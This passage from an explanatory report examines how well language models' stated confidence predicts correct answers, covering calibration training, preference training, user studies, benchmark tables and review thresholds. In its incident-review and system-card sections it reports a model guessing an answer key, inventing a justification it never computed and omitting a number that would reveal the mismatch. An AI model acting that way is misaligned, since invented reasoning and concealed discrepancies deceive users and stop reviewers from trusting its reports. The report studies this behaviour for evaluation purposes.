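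The follow-up run kept all 2,000 questions and changed nothing else. AUROC rose to 0.774. The model now stated 5% confidence for about half its answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% for the other half, of which 77% were right. Shuffling the training confidence figures among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so learning the format alone wasn't enough to produce the improvement. Accuracy was again about 7.5 points below the original level. Training on wrong answers is unlikely to be the main reason, because accuracy had fallen just as much when they were left out.

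Unplanned analyses deserve less weight because a researcher who keeps adjusting a failed method may eventually succeed by luck. Luck probably doesn't explain this improvement, which is large, can be traced to an obvious fault in the training data and disappears in the shuffled control. But the experiment used one small model and one random seed, and it reused the test questions that had exposed the first failure. It is good evidence that a model needs examples of low confidence to learn when to state it, but gives little indication of how well the method would work elsewhere.

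The paper's benchmark also overstates the evidence that the model learned to summarize its samples. It reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and concludes that the trained model's stated confidence recovers about three quarters of their signal. But that AUROC comes from counting correct samples, which requires the answer key, so no model could get the same signal from its samples alone. A fairer comparison is with a probe on the original model's internal state at the end of the answer, which reached 0.837. The trained model's stated confidence was still less informative than that state, which was available before training.

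The skill showed little sign of carrying over to other subjects. On academic multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose from 54% to 77%, which is hard to explain by what the model could have learned from 2,000 trivia questions. The format of its replies also changed, and the control can't be used to tell whether that was the reason, because the scoring program could read an answer in only 66 of the control's 498 replies.

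### Training on human preferences

Another kind of training also affects the confidence that chat models state, whether or not developers intend it to. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour high confidence. They made two copies of each reply, added a confidence score of 7 to 10 out of 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other, and had reward models rate both. The copy with the higher confidence score usually got the higher rating, whether people had preferred or rejected the original reply. The experiment did not directly test whether people also favour high confidence scores. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward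 models rarely contain confidence scores, so the preference for high ones probably comes from something related, such as a preference for replies that sound sure.

Leng and colleagues also compared two chat models with their earlier versions on common-sense questions. Before preference training, the stated scores were spread over the scale, and afterwards they were mostly near the top.

Their calibration results are less clear than this suggests. When Llama 3 8B answered directly, preference training lowered its ECE on four of six question sets. On the common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173 while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence must have risen from about 92.6% to 93.7%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose more. The model that Damani and colleagues rewarded only for correctness shows the same effect on its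 training subject, where ECE fell although the model's stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

*Just Ask for Calibration* found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in several closed models that had undergone preference training. In Llama 2, the comparison gave mixed results. Preference training can worsen the calibration of token probabilities, as it did in Llama 2 70B. The finding doesn't contradict Leng and colleagues, who compared stated confidence before and after training. Preference training may worsen the calibration of both measures and still leave stated confidence better calibrated than token probabilities.

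Leng and colleagues proposed two corrections. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence in preferred replies and low confidence in rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score r for each reply, using the average score of recent replies and the stated confidence s:

adjusted score = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (s − 0.5)

This score is highest when s is 1 for a better-than-average reply and when s is 0 for a worse one. Like the plain-gap penalty, it never makes 0.7 the best figure to state. It still lowered ECE on all six question sets for Llama 3 8B answering directly, from 0.173 to 0.046 on the common-sense questions. But AUROC stayed below 0.59 on every set, so the change was mainly that the overall level of confidence moved closer to the model's accuracy, and confidence remained a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

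## What stated confidence is worth to users and system builders

Most chatbot answers come without a confidence figure, so people use the wording to judge how much to trust them. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well this works with 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The table compares the AUROC of those estimates for the 122 people who read ordinary explanations with the AUROC of the model's own probability, which they never saw.

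| Questions | Model | AUROC, model's probability | AUROC, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic multiple choice | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| Academic multiple choice | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| Short trivia answers | GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The model's probability was the token probability for multiple-choice questions and P(True) for trivia, so the gap is between readers' judgments and an internal signal, not confidence the model stated. The models are also old. But people were only slightly better than chance at spotting errors, and on the multiple-choice questions they mostly erred by trusting the model too much.

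The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had told the model to phrase as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Their estimates followed the phrase closely. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations, 0.57 with the bare phrase).

These phrases came from an instruction and did not depend on how uncertain the model was. Readers responded to them anyway, since they couldn't tell an informed "I'm not sure" from a scripted one. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the estimates for explanations whose phrase matched the model's probability, people's calibration and AUROC both improved. UC Irvine (2025) presented this as a sign that developers can train models to help users gauge uncertainty, which is plausible, but the experiment only selected among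 existing explanations and did not train a model.

### Showing more detail

Displaying confidence doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people with degrees, none of whom worked in medicine, answer eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared replies from GPT-4o mini. Half of the replies were wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. The rest saw one of three displays: a bar showing the model's stated uncertainty about the whole reply, a diagram of the reply's arguments with the model's stated uncertainty about each, or the reply with improbable words shaded red.

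Shading the words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without the diagram, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The single figure had no reliable effect on agreement or checking. It only lowered people's confidence in their own final answers slightly, from 4.25 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups and did not differ reliably.

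The diagram also reorganized the reply into arguments for and against, so its tidy structure, rather than the confidence figures, may have reduced checking. Villavicencio and colleagues note that the displayed figures may have been too high, and more accurate ones might have helped. Still, a designer who adds detailed confidence displays to encourage checking could reduce it instead.

### Evidence from current models

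*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, October 2026) reports how well six models matched three short texts about happiness to their authors, who were 17, 28 and 45. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
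| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The last three did about as well as guessing, with mean confidence of 73% to 88%. A user who picked the most confident model would have picked the least accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost equals its accuracy, yet its figures had no detectable relation to which matches were right. (The correlations also include sessions with other versions of the prompt.)

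The task is very narrow, though. Lee chose the texts because the teenager had written the most formal one, which would mislead any judge who went by style. The study has no human comparison. With only three texts, a negative correlation may just mean that a model was especially sure about one text that it usually misplaced. The study also includes GPT-4o, from 2024, as an older reference point.

*Humanity's Last Exam* covers far more ground, with 2,500 very hard questions in dozens of subjects. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that models give an answer and a confidence figure, which Scale AI scores by a root-mean-square (RMS) version of calibration error:

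RMS error = √( Σ share of answers in group × (accuracy − average confidence)² )

A model that claimed 100% confidence every time would have an RMS calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers, so that share is a useful comparison for each model's actual error. The accuracy and error figures below are Scale AI's from February 2026, as given in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

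| Model | Accuracy | RMS calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34% | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32% | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6% | 83 | 94 |

Gemini was the most accurate, but its calibration was barely better than if it had stated full confidence in every answer. Claude and GPT-5 Pro had similar calibration errors but many more wrong answers, so their stated confidence must have been noticeably lower. Much of the improvement in calibration over weaker models such as Llama therefore comes from getting more questions right.

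The exam probably overstates how overconfident models are in ordinary use, because its makers kept only questions that several leading models had failed. Some of its answer key may also be wrong. A 2025 investigation by the research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions were wrong. Newer models are also more accurate, so the February calibration figures may not apply to them. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% accuracy in August 2026.

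For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used software to summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the model's training. The clearest concerning pattern was a confident final answer that the reasoning trace couldn't support, mostly in mathematics. In one puzzle about folding a cube, the model settled on option B in its trace because such puzzles commonly have that answer. In its reply, it then justified B with an analysis of the cube's diagonals that it had never carried out.

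These episodes come from training, so they don't show how often users see such answers, but early users did complain of overconfident claims. On a broad test of factual knowledge, Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its rate of false answers was 6% higher. Yet it scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's "Overconfidence" test, which checks whether a model reads the documentation before running an unfamiliar command. One can evidently infer little about confidence in answers from a good score on that test, and Anthropic plans to develop new measures.

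### Which property each use needs

Whether figures like these are good enough depends on the use. Suppose someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant replies "yes, 90% sure". Asking a pharmacist takes some effort, and a mistake could be serious. If p is the true chance that the answer is right, accepting it without checking makes sense when:

(1 − p) × cost of a mistake < cost of checking

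If a mistake is five times as bad as having to check, the break-even point is an 80% chance that the answer is correct. Skipping the pharmacist is therefore justified at a true chance of 90% but not at 70%. This person needs the model's stated confidence to be calibrated. A high AUROC doesn't help them, because it measures how well confidence ranks answers and they have only one question.

Calibration on average may not be enough either. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every health question, and is right on 95% of common questions and 65% of questions about drug combinations. If five questions in six are common, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but the confidence it gives someone asking about a drug combination is 25 points too high.

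An automatic escalation rule needs a good ranking instead. Suppose a help desk's assistant gives 1,000 answers a day, 300 of them wrong, and staff can review 200. Picking at random would catch about 60 errors. Reviewing the 200 answers with the lowest stated confidence would catch about 110 if AUROC is 0.71, as it was for Gemma 3 27B on trivia, and if the ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The result would be the same if every stated confidence were 20 points too high. But if the model states 95% for 900 of the answers, confidence can't determine which of those 900 to review.

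An AUROC of 0.71 is much less useful to someone who wants almost no errors. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with that AUROC and a 25% error rate. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce errors to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones. At an AUROC of 0.85, roughly the top of the range they found in published work on factual questions, the loss was still about 28%.

Escalation also depends on the reviewer knowing more than the model. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments generally didn't know more. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

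Stated confidence is useful in an incident review only if it is linked to the process that produced the answer. Anthropic describes a case in which Opus 5 was asked to calculate a company's working capital. It got 3,300, which wasn't among the options, so it tried to guess the answer key and chose J. Its reply left out the number that would have exposed the mismatch and presented a calculation ending in about 3,600. Anthropic found cases this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored.

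A reviewer who saw only the reply would look for an arithmetic mistake. The trace showed the cause, which even a well-calibrated "70% sure" in the reply would not have helped the reviewer find.

Asking a model afterwards to explain its answer is a poor substitute for testing what caused it. Lee told the models who the true authors were and had them explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model, but it was also the least accurate. A reviewer should keep the exact prompt and the trace, then rerun the case with the suspected cause removed. If the weights are open, the reviewer can also test the explanation by intervening on the model's internal states.

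### The practical options

| Option | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stated figure, checked against outcomes | A few tokens per answer and a set of marked answers | When the prompt, model or type of question changes |
| Repeated sampling | Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one | On mistakes the model makes every time |
| Token probability | Almost nothing, if the provider supplies it | On long answers and after written reasoning |
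| Probe | Open weights, marked answers and engineering time | On questions unlike those used to fit it |
| Outside verification | A search, a software test, another model or an expert | Where no source or reviewer can settle the question |

Checking a stated confidence requires collecting answers under the prompt in use and marking them right or wrong. A hundred answers are enough to expose a large error. If 70 of 100 answers rated 90% are right, the 95% interval for their true accuracy runs from about 60% to 78%, which rules out 90%. Telling an accuracy of 90% from one of 87% takes well over a thousand answers.

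The check has to use the real prompt because small changes to the prompt can affect accuracy. When Lee added that the three texts came from a community-college biology final, Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. Any correction fitted to the earlier prompt would have been wrong for the new one unless stated confidence had fallen by the same amount.

Repeated sampling usually ranks answers somewhat better than stated confidence does. Yona and colleagues cite an average AUROC of 0.79 for entropy over meanings, across 30 combinations of model and task. Repeated sampling suits questions with short answers. An assistant that sends emails or changes files can't do the job ten times and compare the results, though it can sample its plan several times before acting.

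Token probability depends on the prompt used to measure it, so that prompt has to stay fixed as well. Probes don't require extra runs, but Yona and colleagues note that they generalize poorly to new kinds of questions, and suggest that the model's internal states may not contain the information needed to recognize some errors. Catching such errors requires outside verification. Running a program's tests or looking up a source provides new evidence, whereas a second model may repeat the first one's mistake.

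### A 90% threshold on answers that are 70% correct

Suppose a company sends out answers without review if their stated confidence is 90% or more, and has staff review the rest. This threshold is sensible if an uncaught mistake costs ten times as much as a review, because at a 10% chance of error, the expected cost of a mistake equals the cost of a review. But if only 700 of 1,000 unreviewed answers are right, the 300 mistakes cost as much as 3,000 reviews. Reviewing all 1,000 answers would have cost a third as much, provided the staff caught every error.

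Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, and 700 are correct. Relabelling the answers as 70% makes the stated confidence match their accuracy and shows that the group should not have skipped review, but it doesn't identify which 300 are wrong.

Raising the threshold lowers the error rate only if answers with higher stated confidence are right more often. Suppose the model rated 600 of the answers at 90%, of which 372 were right, and 400 at 95%, of which 328 were right. A threshold of 95% accepts only those 400 answers, and 72 of them are wrong. That 18% error rate is still well above the 10% the company wanted, and 372 correct answers now go to review.

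The company may do better by adding a second signal. It could run each of the 1,000 questions four more times and send only the answers that are the same in all five runs. If 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones pass this test (an AUROC of 0.80), the company sends 620 answers, of which 60 are wrong, an error rate just under 10%. This takes 4,000 extra runs and leaves 380 answers to review. More sampling may not remove the remaining 60 mistakes, because the model may give the same wrong answer each time. If 60 mistakes are still too many, someone has to check the answers against an outside source.

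### The case for using it anyway

Stated confidence still has practical advantages. It uses a few tokens, works with any chat model and needs no access to probabilities or weights. For a company that buys a closed model, the realistic alternatives are often repeated sampling, which multiplies the cost, or no confidence signal.

After a model has reasoned in writing, its stated confidence can also rank answers better than token probability does, as it did in some of Kumaran's comparisons. Kumaran argues that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. Even if that is true, a help desk can use it to choose answers for review, as long as the answers with low stated confidence are wrong more often than the others.

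A team can easily test whether a model's stated confidence helps identify wrong answers. It can record the confidence figures for a few weeks without acting on them, mark a random sample of the answers, and check whether those with low confidence are wrong more often. If they aren't, the team has lost very little. If they are, it can start sending low-confidence answers to review and keep marking a few high-confidence ones to find out when the pattern changes.
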